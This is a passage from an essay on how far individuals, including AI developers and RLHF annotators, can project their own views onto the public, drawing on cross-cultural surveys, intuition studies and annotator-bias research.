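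Fischer and Schwartz found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. People everywhere gave high importance to values associated with autonomy, relatedness and competence. Only conformity fit the pattern expected of a value that people get from their national culture. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) reports that, in these results, differences between countries accounted for an average of only 2–12% of the variance.

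Such figures could be too low if people rate themselves against their compatriots. A very obedient person in a very obedient country would then report average obedience, and the difference between countries would disappear from the data. Fischer and Schwartz tested for this, and for national habits in using rating scales, and ruled out both as explanations. Other estimates are also fairly low. *Personality traits across countries* attributes an average of 1.8% of the variation in personality to differences between countries, and *Differences in work values* (2014) attributes about 15% of the variation in work values to them.

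Henrich and colleagues and Fischer and Schwartz can both be right. Calling a group an outlier describes where it ranks among groups, which is z in the formula above, while the intraclass correlation measures how far apart the groups are. Westerners could have the highest average in the world on some trait and still overlap almost completely with everyone else. The two sides also studied different things. Values and personality are a small part of psychology, and we can't infer much about optical illusions from results on either.

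In a newer study, *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”*, Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025) compared many topics using the answers that 87,882 World Values Survey participants in 59 countries gave to 243 questions. Independent judges had assigned the questions to topics. The researchers calculated the intraclass correlation for each question and averaged the results by topic.

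The table applies these averages to someone who does not know that her country is two standard deviations from the average country. As in the earlier example, the standard deviation among individuals is 30 points and the self-weight is 0.31. The last column shows how far, on average, living in that country would shift a resident's estimate of the world average. The personality figure comes from *Personality traits across countries* and the rest from Palikot and colleagues.

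| Topic | Share of variance between countries | Her country's distance from the average, in individual standard deviations | Resulting error in her estimate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 1.8% | 0.27 | 2.5 |
| Science and technology | 9% | 0.60 | 5.5 |
| The economy | 13% | 0.72 | 6.7 |
| Corruption, migration | 17% | 0.82 | 7.6 |
| Religion | 26% | 1.02 | 9.4 |
| Sexuality | 31% | 1.11 | 10.3 |

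Being from an unusual country adds about four times as much error to a person's projections about sexuality as to those about personality. But even on sexuality, 69% of the variance is between people in the same country, and no topic varied more between countries than within them. The importance people attach to family varied very little from country to country.

These percentages are rough. When Palikot and colleagues added data from the European Values Study, which brought in many more Western countries, the new results correlated with the old ones at only 0.60, so how cultural a topic appears depends partly on which countries are sampled. Careless or changeable answers also inflate the variance within countries. If such noise made up 30% of the total variance, an observed intraclass correlation of 10% would correspond to about 14% for people's settled views.

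The figures can also change over time. *Worldwide divergence of values*, a 2024 analysis of 76 countries, tracked how far apart country averages were on 40 survey questions. Values about tolerance and self-expression have diverged, especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. A Westerner who projects her views on those questions is probably making a larger mistake than her parents would have.

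### From shared values to different choices

People in different countries often seem very different to one another, even when their values are similar. Hanel and colleagues suggest that this may be because people agree about a value in the abstract but connect it with different behaviour. They mention a survey in which three-quarters of people in Ontario thought that Muslim immigrants had fundamentally different values from their own.

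To test this, they asked 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to describe situations in which a given value mattered, covering 23 values. The typical examples differed between countries in several ways, but they also varied a lot within each country. In a second study with 677 participants, people could match the examples to the right values even when only people from another country had produced them, so they could recognize examples they would not have come up with.

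Hanel and colleagues also describe earlier work on equality. Turkish respondents valued equality as much as people in other European countries did, but endorsed gender equality less strongly. Valuing equality and endorsing gender equality were slightly negatively related in Turkey, but positively related in most of the other countries. A Swede could have guessed correctly that Turks care about equality, then wrongly assumed that they wanted the same policies as she did.

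Moral choices can vary in the same way. In the Moral Machine experiment, published in *Nature* in 2018, Edmond Awad and colleagues set up a website where visitors decided what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. In each dilemma, the car would kill one set of characters if it stayed on course and another if it swerved. The characters differed in number, age, sex, fitness, social status and species, and in whether they were crossing the road legally. The site collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories.

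Overall, visitors showed the strongest preferences for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The 130 countries with at least 100 respondents fell into three clusters, which the researchers called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which included Japan, Taiwan and several Muslim countries. The preference for saving humans over pets was much weaker in the Southern cluster, made up largely of Latin American countries.

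An American who used her own choices to predict choices in Japan would therefore have done well on questions about the number of lives and poorly on questions about age. Most of the visitors were young, college-educated men, so they were not representative of their countries. Within this sample, characteristics such as age, income and political views made little difference to people's choices. But visitors to such a website may be more alike than their compatriots are, so the experiment is better evidence that regions differ than that people within a region agree.

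In a later study (2020), Awad and colleagues gave 70,000 people in 42 countries three versions of the trolley problem, in which one can save five people from a runaway trolley at the cost of one life. In the first, one diverts the trolley onto a side track, where it kills one person. In the second, the side track loops back to the main track, so the person's body has to stop the trolley. In the third, one pushes a man off a footbridge into its path. Approval of the sacrifice varied considerably between countries, but in every country it was highest in the first version and lowest in the third.

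Everyday manners show a similar pattern. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* covers 150 combinations of a behaviour and a situation. The researchers split societies into more and less individualist halves and compared how often people in each half objected that a behaviour was inconsiderate, vulgar or senseless. Combinations that drew a given objection more often in one half tended to draw it more often in the other.

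An unusual person can be quite wrong about how strongly others approve of something and still be right about which of two things they approve of more. If a group's answers to a set of questions are all 15 points too high, their order is still correct. The order changes only if the group deviates by different amounts on different questions, as the Eastern and Southern clusters did.

### Linguists judging sentences

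Linguists who study syntax base their theories largely on judgements of how acceptable a sentence sounds. Traditionally, they have relied on their own judgements and on informal checks with colleagues. Critics have long suspected that knowing the theories affects these judgements.

Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida (2013), in *A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments using a random sample*, tested linguists' judgements on ordinary speakers. They drew examples at random from articles published in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* between 2001 and 2010. Each example was a pair of similar English sentences, one of which linguists had marked as less acceptable. In all, 936 people with no training in linguistics judged 149 pairs. Some rated the sentences on a seven-point scale, some rated them relative to a reference sentence, and some chose the better sentence of each pair.

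When people chose between the sentences in a pair, most sided with the linguists on 145 of the 149 pairs, and the difference was statistically significant on 141. Agreement ranged from 85% to 99% depending on the task and the statistical test. Sprouse and colleagues prefer an estimate of 95%, with a margin of error of just over 5 percentage points. Where ordinary speakers didn't agree with the linguists, they usually showed no clear preference. The average response went against the linguists on at most five pairs in any task.

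Sprouse and colleagues point out that agreement does not prove the judgements are correct, because linguists and ordinary speakers could share a mistake about the grammar. That matters less for projection, which only requires that linguists' judgements predict other people's. On these pairs they did so very well, even though linguists pay far more attention to language than most people do.

It probably helped that the linguists only had to say which sentence of a pair was better, which is easier than predicting how acceptable people will find a single sentence. It probably also helped that linguists often ask others before they publish, so the published judgements did not rest only on their own intuitions. The study covered only simple judgements of acceptability, which made up about 48% of the English examples in the journal. The same success may not extend to questions about what a sentence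 can mean or whom a pronoun refers to.

FORRT, an open-research network that catalogues replications, lists one successful replication of the study, by Mahowald and colleagues in 2016. Like Sprouse and colleagues, they found that the differences ordinary speakers perceive range from very large to small or non-existent. A linguist who can barely hear a contrast herself therefore has less reason to expect others to hear it.

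### Philosophers judging cases

Philosophers also consult themselves when they test a theory by asking whether an imaginary case counts as knowledge or free action. Frank Jackson explained in *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998) that a person's intuitions about such cases reveal that person's own concept, and reveal the common concept only so far as the person is typical.

Jackson thought that people often know they are typical and can then generalize from themselves. He did not object to opinion polls where they were necessary, and he remarked that anyone who presents a famous case to a class of students is already doing fieldwork. His is the exchangeability argument for projection, and it rests on the premise that one is typical, which evidence can overturn.

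The standard test cases come from Edmund Gettier, who in 1963 described people who have a justified true belief but do not seem to have knowledge. In one later version, Bob believes his friend Jill drives an American car because she has driven a Buick for years. Unknown to Bob, thieves have taken the Buick and Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. Bob's belief is true, but only by luck, and most philosophers say he does not know that Jill drives an American car.

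Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich gave this case to students at Rutgers University and published the results in 2001. Of 66 students with a Western background, 74% said that Bob only believed it, compared with 43% of 23 students of East Asian background and 39% of 23 with roots in the Indian subcontinent. If these results had held up, a Western philosopher's intuition would have been a poor guide to what much of humanity means by knowledge.

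Several teams, including Minsun Kim and Yuan Yuan in 2015, tried to replicate the reported cultural difference in intuitions about Gettier cases and failed to find it. Edouard Machery, Stich and others then tested Gettier cases on people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States, and later at 24 sites around the world in 17 languages. They concluded that people in very different cultures share the intuition that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. The original result was probably a fluke, since the smaller groups had only 23 people each.

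A second early finding has held up better. In 2004 Machery, Ron Mallon, Nichols and Stich gave students in New Jersey and Hong Kong a story in which Gödel, famous for a theorem about arithmetic, had stolen it from a man called Schmidt. They asked whether someone who has heard only that Gödel proved the theorem means the thief or Schmidt when he uses the name "Gödel". The philosopher Saul Kripke had argued that he means the thief. About 57% of the American answers agreed with Kripke, compared with about 32% of the Hong Kong answers.

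Barry Lam challenged this result with stories in Cantonese, and Machery and colleagues replied with a Chinese translation of the Gödel story that again produced the difference. Later researchers have mostly found it too, though its size depends on the wording. But 43% of the American answers also went against Kripke, so an American philosopher who shares his intuition could not safely attribute it even to other Americans.

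The Gödel case also shows how a modest intraclass correlation can mislead. If the two groups were equally large and each answer counted separately, the 25-point gap would account for only about 6% of the variance. Yet the majority opinion differs between New Jersey and Hong Kong. When people are almost evenly divided, a small difference between someone's group and the population is enough to make them wrong about what most people think.

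Philosophers' profession may make them more unusual than their nationality does. In 2020 Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman compared about 200 philosophers with academics from seven other disciplines and with laypeople. Laypeople and the other academics attributed knowledge in some Gettier cases where philosophers did not. Laypeople apparently deny knowledge in other Gettier cases, but philosophers deny it more uniformly.

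Jackson's classroom fieldwork might not reveal this. Students who find the standard verdict baffling may keep quiet or drop the subject, so those who become philosophers could be the ones who agreed from the start. This selection would be like that in the earlier example of developers who like AI. Training could also have changed the philosophers' intuitions, and Starmans and Friedman's comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

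### Where an untypical person can project

The linguists did better than the philosophers, perhaps partly because everyday life corrects people's grammar. A child who forms sentences in an unusual way hears other people form them differently thousands of times, and linguists still hear ordinary speech every day. People rarely need to agree with their neighbours about whether Bob knows what car Jill drives, so philosophers' judgments can drift away from the public's without the philosophers noticing.

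This suggests that an untypical person can project most safely on matters where people constantly have to coordinate with those outside their own group. Projecting an order of preference is safer than projecting a level of approval, and projecting a general value is safer than projecting a view about how to apply it. Religion and sexuality are poor subjects for projection across countries, and caution is needed on any subject where opinion is almost evenly split.

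A low intraclass correlation means only that group membership adds little error. People in every country vary so much in personality that one person's self-description is weak evidence about the average, whether or not she comes from an unusual place. Projection works much better for clear contrasts in grammar, because speakers agree with one another and with linguists.

The groups compared also have to reflect the way in which a person is unusual. Attitudes to science and technology differ relatively little between countries, but AI developers may still not share the public's attitude to technology, because their work selects for an interest in it. A developer who wants to predict opinions about AI therefore needs to know how much those opinions differ between occupations, even if her country is typical.

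## How AI developers differ from the public

The most detailed comparison between people who work on AI and everyone else is the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). Pew, an American polling organisation, asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions in the second half of 2024. It drew the adults from a panel it had recruited by randomly sampling home addresses. Nobody keeps a list of AI experts, so the researchers compiled one from the authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences, which ranged from machine learning to business, policy and ethics.

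### Who the experts are

Of the experts, 74% were men and 21% were women, and 86% had a postgraduate degree. Four in ten were under 30, and only 15% were 45 or older. Half were Asian, 32% were white, 5% were Hispanic and 2% were Black. About half of American adults are women, and on average American adults are older than the experts and have much less formal education.

These figures describe the roughly 12% of people on the list who replied, and McClain and colleagues did not design the survey to measure the AI workforce. Two-thirds of the experts worked at universities and only 21% at private companies, so most are better described as researchers than as developers of commercial products. All of them lived in the United States, so the survey cannot show how the world's AI developers are spread across countries, or how developers in China or India compare with the public there.

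### Large gaps and small ones

The table lists some of the largest and smallest differences between the experts and the public. The last column shows the share of the variance that would lie between the two groups if they were the same size, calculated in the same rough way as for the Gödel case.

| Opinion | Experts | Public | Gap in points | Share of variance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
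| AI is very likely to make people more productive | 74% | 17% | 57 | 33% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm me | 76% | 24% | 52 | 27% |
| AI will be good for how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% | 50 | 25% |
| AI will be good for medical care | 84% | 44% | 40 | 17% |
| AI will be good for the United States | 56% | 17% | 39 | 16% |
| I am very concerned about AI causing job losses | 25% | 56% | −31 | 10% |
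| AI will be good for elections | 11% | 9% | 2 | under 1% |
| I want more control over AI in my life | 57% | 55% | 2 | under 1% |
| I am very concerned about biased decisions by AI | 55% | 55% | 0 | 0% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for cashiers | 73% | 73% | 0 | 0% |

On productivity, a third of the variance lies between AI experts and the public. That is about as much as lies between countries on sexuality, the topic that varied most in the previous section's table, although comparing two groups is not strictly equivalent to comparing 59 countries. Experts, however, are just as worried as the public about biased decisions, and in both groups more people fear that the government will regulate AI too little than too much. A developer who assumed that she was untypical on every question about AI would therefore ignore good evidence about what the public thinks.

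Her sense of where AI will do more or less good is also a better guide to the public's views than her overall enthusiasm. Of seven areas, the public and the experts were both most hopeful about medical care, and both put the arts fifth, news sixth and elections last. Jobs, the economy and schools came in between. The two orders differed only on schools, which came second for the public and fourth for the experts, and only four points separated the public's second place from its fifth.

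A third of the public could not say whether AI would benefit or harm them, compared with 9% of experts. This uncertainty explains little of the gap between the groups, because among people who did take a side, 84% of experts and 36% of the public expected to benefit.

These results would change the estimate in the running example, where a developer rated her own comfort with medical AI at 80 and assumed that developers were about 15 points more comfortable than the public. If answers in both groups follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 30 points, the 84% and 44% who expect AI to be good for medical care correspond to averages about 34 points apart. This is only a rough guide to the group deviation, because expecting good effects is not the same as feeling comfortable. If she uses 34 instead of 15, her estimate of the public's average falls from about 54 to about 49. That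 is slightly below the 50 she expected before considering her own rating, because 80 is a little lower than she should now expect from a developer.

The levels may have changed since 2024, when only a third of the adults had used a chatbot, compared with 98% of the experts.

### Does sharing the public's demographics help?

Some of the gap could arise because most of the experts were men, and men were more positive about AI in both groups. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women thought AI would be good for the United States, compared with 22% of men and 12% of women among the public. If the experts had included equal numbers of men and women, their overall figure would have been about 50% instead of 56%, still almost three times the public's 17%.

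Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, give reason to doubt that a company can avoid the problem just by asking its female developers what women want, or its Black developers what Black people want. They collected hopes and fears about AI from *Time* magazine's interviews with the people on its 2023 list of the 100 most influential people in AI. Then they showed pairs of these statements to 330 Americans, a sample that matched the population in age, sex, ethnicity and political leaning. Participants imagined looking back from ten years in the future and chose which of the two they would wish society had spent money on.

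The votes produced a ranking of 20 hopes and 20 fears by their importance to the public. For each group of influencers, the researchers averaged the positions of the group's statements in this ranking, from 0 at the top to 1 at the bottom. Statements the group made more often counted for more. A score of 0 means complete agreement with the public's priorities, and statements picked at random would score 0.5 on average.

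Influencers under 38, academics and non-billionaires came closest to the public. But women and people of colour on the list each matched their counterparts in the public poorly.

This evidence is suggestive rather than strong. The influencers never answered the survey, and *Time*'s journalists tailored each interview to the person's achievements, so a founder's stated hopes may reflect the topic of the conversation more than her priorities. The list also includes artists and policymakers, and any subgroup of its 100 people is small.

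Pew found that female experts were 24 points more positive than women in the public about whether AI would be good for the country, while male experts were 41 points more positive than men in the public. A female developer who estimates the public's views from her own therefore needs a smaller correction than a male developer does, but she still needs one.

### Similar forecasts, different policies

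Developers and the public can expect much the same future and still disagree about what to do. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola et al., 2025) surveyed 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences and a nationally representative sample of 825 American adults in May 2024. It defined subjective experience as having a first-person perspective on the world, which includes seeing, hearing and feeling pleasure or pain.

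The median AI researcher gave a 25% chance that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by 2034, and the median member of the public gave 30%. The medians for 2100 were 70% for researchers and 60% for the public. Dreksler and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each person's answers and found no significant difference between the groups' forecasts. But the public gave a higher median probability that such systems would never exist, 25% compared with 10% among researchers.

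Forecasts varied far more within each group than between the two groups. For 2034, the standard deviation was about 32 points in both groups, while their averages were only 2 points apart. An AI researcher's own forecast is therefore about as good a guide to the public's average as a randomly chosen adult's, though neither is very informative.

The groups differed much more on policy. Only 17% of AI researchers agreed that developers should never choose to build AI systems with subjective experience, and 59% disagreed. Among the public, 41% agreed and 31% disagreed. Two-thirds of the public wanted governments to regulate such systems immediately, but researchers were split, with 41% in favour and 40% against.

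A researcher who learned that her forecasts of when AI systems with subjective experience will arrive were typical of the public might assume that her other views on the subject were typical too, and would then misjudge the public's view of regulation. The two groups may differ on regulation partly because 59% of the public, but only 46% of researchers, thought that such systems would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without subjective experience.

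### What AI researchers thought the public believed

Dreksler and colleagues also asked people to guess the median forecasts. For 2034, AI researchers guessed on average that the public's median was 53%, when it was actually 30%. They guessed that their own group's median was 44%, when it was actually 25%.

Simple projection would not produce these errors. The researchers' own forecasts for 2034 averaged 34%, which is higher than their median because some of them gave very high probabilities. If every researcher had guessed that the public's forecast matched their own, the average guess would have been 34%, or 4 points too high. Their actual average guess was 19 points higher. Projection would also have been accurate on average for their own group, since each of them belonged to it, yet they overestimated their colleagues' forecasts by a similar amount.

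The AI researchers were right that the public's median was higher than their own group's, but they thought the difference was 9 points when it was 5. Their larger error was believing that other people, including other AI researchers, gave much higher probabilities than they did themselves. This looks more like pluralistic ignorance, the error of believing that others disagree with you more than they do, than like projection. Perhaps news coverage had made belief in conscious machines seem more common than it was. In 2022, a Google engineer drew wide attention by claiming that one of the company's language models had developed subjective experience.

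The researchers' own forecasts averaged 34%, and their guesses for the public averaged 53%. In the deviation model, with a self-weight of 0.31 and no correction for their group, they would have needed a prior expectation of about 62% to produce that average guess. So they may still have projected to some extent. Researchers who gave high forecasts may have guessed higher for the public than those who gave low ones, and averages alone cannot rule that out.

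The form of the question also mattered. Both groups accurately estimated their own group's timeline when the question gave a probability and asked for the year AI would reach it.

### Training on other people's work

AI companies train their models largely on text, images and video that other people made, much of it under copyright. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, asked 76 AI practitioners from universities and industry and 212 members of the public whether companies should be able to train models on publicly available data, such as social media posts and YouTube videos, without explicit informed consent. Among the practitioners, 31% said yes, compared with 4% of the public.

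Most practitioners (64%) and most of the public (90%) opposed the practice. A practitioner who opposes it and assumes that most people agree with her is right, and may even underestimate how many do. One who supports it could easily imagine that a quarter of the public agrees with him, but only 4% of the public in this sample did.

The exact percentages are weak evidence because they come from a convenience sample. Loakman and Lin recruited people through university mailing lists, social media, industry contacts and a website where people fill in each other's surveys, and encouraged participants to share the questionnaire. Most respondents were European, over half were born between 1981 and 1996, and 30% of the public group worked in technology outside AI.

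The size of the gap between AI specialists and the public depends on the sample. In Loakman and Lin's survey, 33% of practitioners and 10% of the public expected AI to have a good effect on society in the long term. In Pew's, 56% of experts and 17% of the public expected it to be good for the United States. The specialists were more favourable in both surveys, but by 23 points in the first and 39 in the second, so we can be more confident about the direction of the difference than about its size.

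### Selection, knowledge and financial interest

Developers might differ from the public because people who like AI choose to work on it, because the work teaches them things other people do not know, or because they profit from AI. A developer who wants to correct for the gap needs some idea of which causes apply, since each calls for a different correction.

People who like AI are more likely to become AI developers, so a developer's liking for AI is almost worthless as evidence that the public likes it, as the earlier example of 1,000 developers showed. Her doubts about AI can still be informative. She cannot correct for this selection by imagining what she would think without her training, because she probably liked AI before she was trained. She would do better to think of people who had the same opportunities but chose other careers, such as her siblings or old schoolfriends.

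Selection for enthusiasm is probably only part of the explanation. If people needed a certain level of enthusiasm to enter the field, the women who entered should be roughly as enthusiastic as the men, but in Pew's survey, 53% of male experts and only 30% of female experts were more excited than concerned about AI. Some of these women may have entered the field to study AI's harms, since the 21 conferences included several on fairness and ethics.

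If developers and the public disagree because developers know more, a developer's own answer better predicts what the public would think if it knew what she knows than what it thinks now. This doesn't settle whether the informed opinion should count for more. To estimate what the public thinks now, she should try to remember what she thought before she learned the relevant facts, which is hard to do honestly.

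Experts' knowledge can mislead them about what other people think. When Pew asked how often Americans interact with AI, 79% of the experts said at least several times a day, but only 27% of the public said they did so themselves. The experts may well be right, because people often use AI without noticing it, for example on social media. But an expert who relied on that knowledge could badly overestimate how much AI people think they use.

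Knowledge can also make experts more pessimistic than the public. Of the experts, 62% expected AI to reduce the number of truck-driving jobs, compared with 33% of the public, and they were also more pessimistic about jobs for lawyers. A developer who predicted the public's views by making all her own answers gloomier would get these questions wrong. But knowledge doesn't explain every disagreement. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, AI researchers and the public had similar expectations about when AI might have subjective experience, so different expectations about timing cannot explain their disagreement over whether to build such AI.

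Financial interest matters most on questions about a person's own prospects. When 76% of experts and 24% of the public say that AI is more likely to benefit than harm them, both groups may be right. An engineer whose salary rises with demand for AI and a clerk who could lose her job to it might agree on the facts and share the same values, yet give opposite answers. To predict the clerk's answer, the engineer should ask what he would say if he had her job.

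Loakman and Lin suggest that financial interest may also explain the disagreement over training data. Practitioners can advance their careers by building models faster, and seeking permission slows them down. Members of the public gain less from better models and may see companies profiting from unpaid work.

In Pew's survey of AI experts, 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Both groups presumably know a good deal about AI, so a difference in knowledge is unlikely to explain the gap. Selection might explain it, because people who trust AI companies are more willing to work for them.

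A developer at a private company can correct her estimate without settling which it is. The public's figure was 59%, so she should expect other people to trust companies considerably less than her colleagues do. She would have missed this if she had looked only at the average for all experts, which was 55%, close to the public's figure, because most of the experts worked at universities.

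## Annotator pools and why numbers do not cure a shared deviation

AI companies rely partly on their developers to guess what people want from a model, but they also pay annotators to compare the model's answers, and they train the model on the results. As the number of annotators grows, individual deviations tend to cancel out, but a deviation that the whole group shares remains.

### How ratings train a model

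The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) divides it into three stages. First, developers fine-tune a language model on examples of good responses. Annotators then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers use the comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, to score responses. Finally, developers adjust the language model so that its responses score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned version.

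Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry formula. If two responses have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that an annotator prefers the first is

1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. If annotators split evenly between two responses, the scores should be equal. If 53% prefer the first, its score should be about 0.12 higher. The reward model then scores responses that no annotator has read, so the annotators' choices stand in for users' preferences.

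*PEBS* (2026) proposes a way to model each rater separately and points out that the standard method ignores who made each choice. The standard method fits an average rater who may not resemble any actual one. If annotators are meant to represent users, this average has to be close to the average user.

Even a small shared lean can affect the finished model. In an example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, annotators make 20% of their choices under conditions that raise the probability of picking a certain kind of response by 15 percentage points. This raises the overall probability by 3 points, which turns an even split into 53% and creates a score difference of 0.12. If the last stage of training worked perfectly, the odds of the model giving the favoured response would rise by a factor of e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ at 0.1, the odds would more than triple. These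 figures are illustrative, and real training may stop well short of the ideal solution.

### Who the annotators are

The early figures come from OpenAI. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) includes a voluntary survey of 21 labellers, who had varied backgrounds but were more likely to be White and American. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, describes quite a different group. According to *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022), OpenAI had hired 40 labellers through Upwork and Scale AI, two companies that supply online workers.

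Nineteen of the InstructGPT labellers answered the survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35 and nobody was over 64. Nearly nine in ten had a university degree. With so few respondents, each person accounts for about 5 percentage points.

In *Position*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) describe annotators as predominantly Western without measuring this, and the InstructGPT labellers do not fit the description. Age and education set those labellers apart from the general public more clearly than any Western origin did.

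OpenAI also selected its labellers partly for agreeing with its own researchers. It could not legally hire contractors by demographic group, and instead tested applicants on tasks such as flagging sensitive text and ranking responses, aiming for about 75% agreement with the researchers' answers. Such a test screens out careless workers, but also careful people who see things differently from the researchers. In the deviation model, it lowers the individual variance S and may pull the group deviation g towards the developers' own.

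Annotators also share instructions. OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness first when producing the training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A different group following the same instructions would have shared some of the same tendencies.

We know less about the people who train current models. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) notes that companies disclose little about the process. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk found only partial information in public reporting, which describes outside vendors, regionally concentrated teams and platforms with tens of thousands of workers.

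The better recent figures come from research projects that set out to recruit varied participants. PRISM, a dataset from 2024, covers 1,500 people in 75 countries, including samples that match the British and American censuses. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale warn that all were English-speaking crowdworkers and that few came from the Global South. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in Britain and the United States across 22 demographic groups. The researchers work for Prolific, the platform that supplied the participants. The people AI companies hire may be very different from those these projects made an effort to recruit.

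### How much background affects the labels

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Maarten Sap and colleagues studied how people's identities and beliefs affect their ratings of toxic language. According to Maurer, Linde and Lapesa's summary in *Who and What?* (2026), more conservative annotators rated anti-Black statements as less toxic than other annotators did, but rated text in African American English as more toxic. No single correction for conservative annotators would have worked on both kinds of text, because their ratings deviated in opposite directions.

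In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined how much annotators' backgrounds explain their disagreement. They split each label into a baseline for the text, a deviation for the annotator's demographic profile and an individual remainder. This is the deviation model applied to one text at a time. They used three datasets in which many people judged the same texts. DICES (2023) averages 81 ratings per chatbot conversation, D3CODE (2024) has labels from more than 4,000 people in 21 countries, and POPQUORN (2023) has about nine labels for each of 1,500 Reddit comments.

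No single characteristic, such as age or gender, explained more than 1.7% of the disagreement about a text in DICES, 2.6% in POPQUORN or 6.2% in D3CODE. Overall, two annotators agreed 63–71% of the time, and whether they came from the same demographic group changed this rate by at most 3.1 percentage points.

The associations are similarly small for political content. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) reports how strongly annotators' education and place of residence were related to their labels of posts about American elections. Where the relationship was statistically significant, Cramér's V was between about 0.07 and 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. For yes-or-no labels, squaring V gives the share of variance explained, about 0.5% to 2%.

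Maurer and colleagues used a stricter method on four datasets of harmful language. Their statistical model accounted for some people labeling everything as more offensive than others do. Otherwise, a few harsh annotators who happen to be older can make age look important. In POPQUORN, 262 people produced 13,036 labels, about 50 each, so there were far fewer independent opinions than labels.

With the allowance in place, no annotator characteristic had a clear effect of its own in POPQUORN or in a second dataset with 1,385 annotators. An earlier analysis of POPQUORN had found such effects. But the method is designed to shrink small and uncertain effects towards zero, so it could have missed weak ones.

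The remaining effects were mostly combinations. Hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger ones'. Ratings tended to fall with age among conservatives and rise with age among liberals. When Maurer and colleagues split the D3CODE annotators at random into two similar halves, only about half of the effects appeared in both, so some of these combinations may reflect who happened to take part. However, *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) reports that background contributes substantially to predicting labels when a model uses many characteristics together. An earlier study that used one characteristic at a time found no improvement.

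One group's labels can also differ greatly from another's even when demographics explain little of the overall variance. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) attributes 92% of the variance in labels of sexism to differences between the tweets, leaving 8% for demographics and everything else. Yet the odds that annotators from Africa would call a tweet sexist were 6% of the odds for annotators from the comparison region.

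Judgements about what makes a good AI model also vary with background. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed what the PRISM participants wrote when asked how an AI model should behave. Allowing for other characteristics, men were 12.5 percentage points less likely than women to ask for friendliness and warmth, which 23% of all participants requested. With equal numbers of men and women, this gap would account for about 2% of the variance in whether people asked for warmth. People with a graduate degree were 10.7 points more likely than others to ask for truthfulness. The analysis was exploratory, and participants may have wanted things they did not think to mention.

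Petrova and colleagues had people talk to two anonymous models at once and choose the better one. Age affected the rankings most. A model's rank among the 28 tested differed by an average of 2.8 places between an age group and the population as a whole, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. One model from the French company Mistral came first among Americans aged 18–34 and fifth among those over 54. In Britain it fell from second to tenth. Many of the lower-ranked models were nearly tied, so small random differences could have moved them several places. Still, a pool as young as OpenAI's in 2022 would have missed much of what older users prefer.

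### Experts and crowdworkers

Companies also choose between crowdworkers and screened experts. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares the two using a dataset in which two experts and two crowdworkers judged each of 10,461 pairs of responses. On the 2,885 pairs where the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

That is weaker evidence of a shared deviation than it seems, because two people are a very small sample. Suppose experts and crowdworkers had identical tastes, with 82% of each group preferring one response and 18% the other. When two experts agreed with each other and two crowdworkers did too, the pairs would still pick opposite winners about 9% of the time by chance. The two experts disagreed with each other on half of all items.

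The models' overall win rates are more informative, since each averages over thousands of judgements. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed them by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. The ranking of the six models stayed the same, but Jha estimates that a change of this size would reorder at least two models in 28% of six-model rankings and 86% of ten-model rankings.

Replacing people with an AI judge might not remove the problem. Jha tested three language models as judges, and all three agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 points, though Jha could not establish why.

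### The error that averaging leaves

Suppose that n annotators from one group each rate their comfort with medical AI, as the developer did in the running example. Each answer is μ + g + e, and g is the same for all of them. Their average is therefore

μ + g + (the average of n individual deviations).

If the individual deviations are independent, their average has variance S/n, which shrinks as the pool grows. The group deviation is the same number however many people share it, so its variance stays at D. After one subtracts the expected deviation b, the pool's error variance is

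D + S/n,

and the weight that the pool's average deserves is

w = V / (V + D + S/n).

With one annotator, this is the self-weight from before. The table uses the same figures, V = 400, S = 900 and D = 225. It compares a random sample of the public, for whom D is zero, with a pool from one unusual group. The last two columns give the remaining uncertainty about the public's average as a standard deviation, which started at 20 points.

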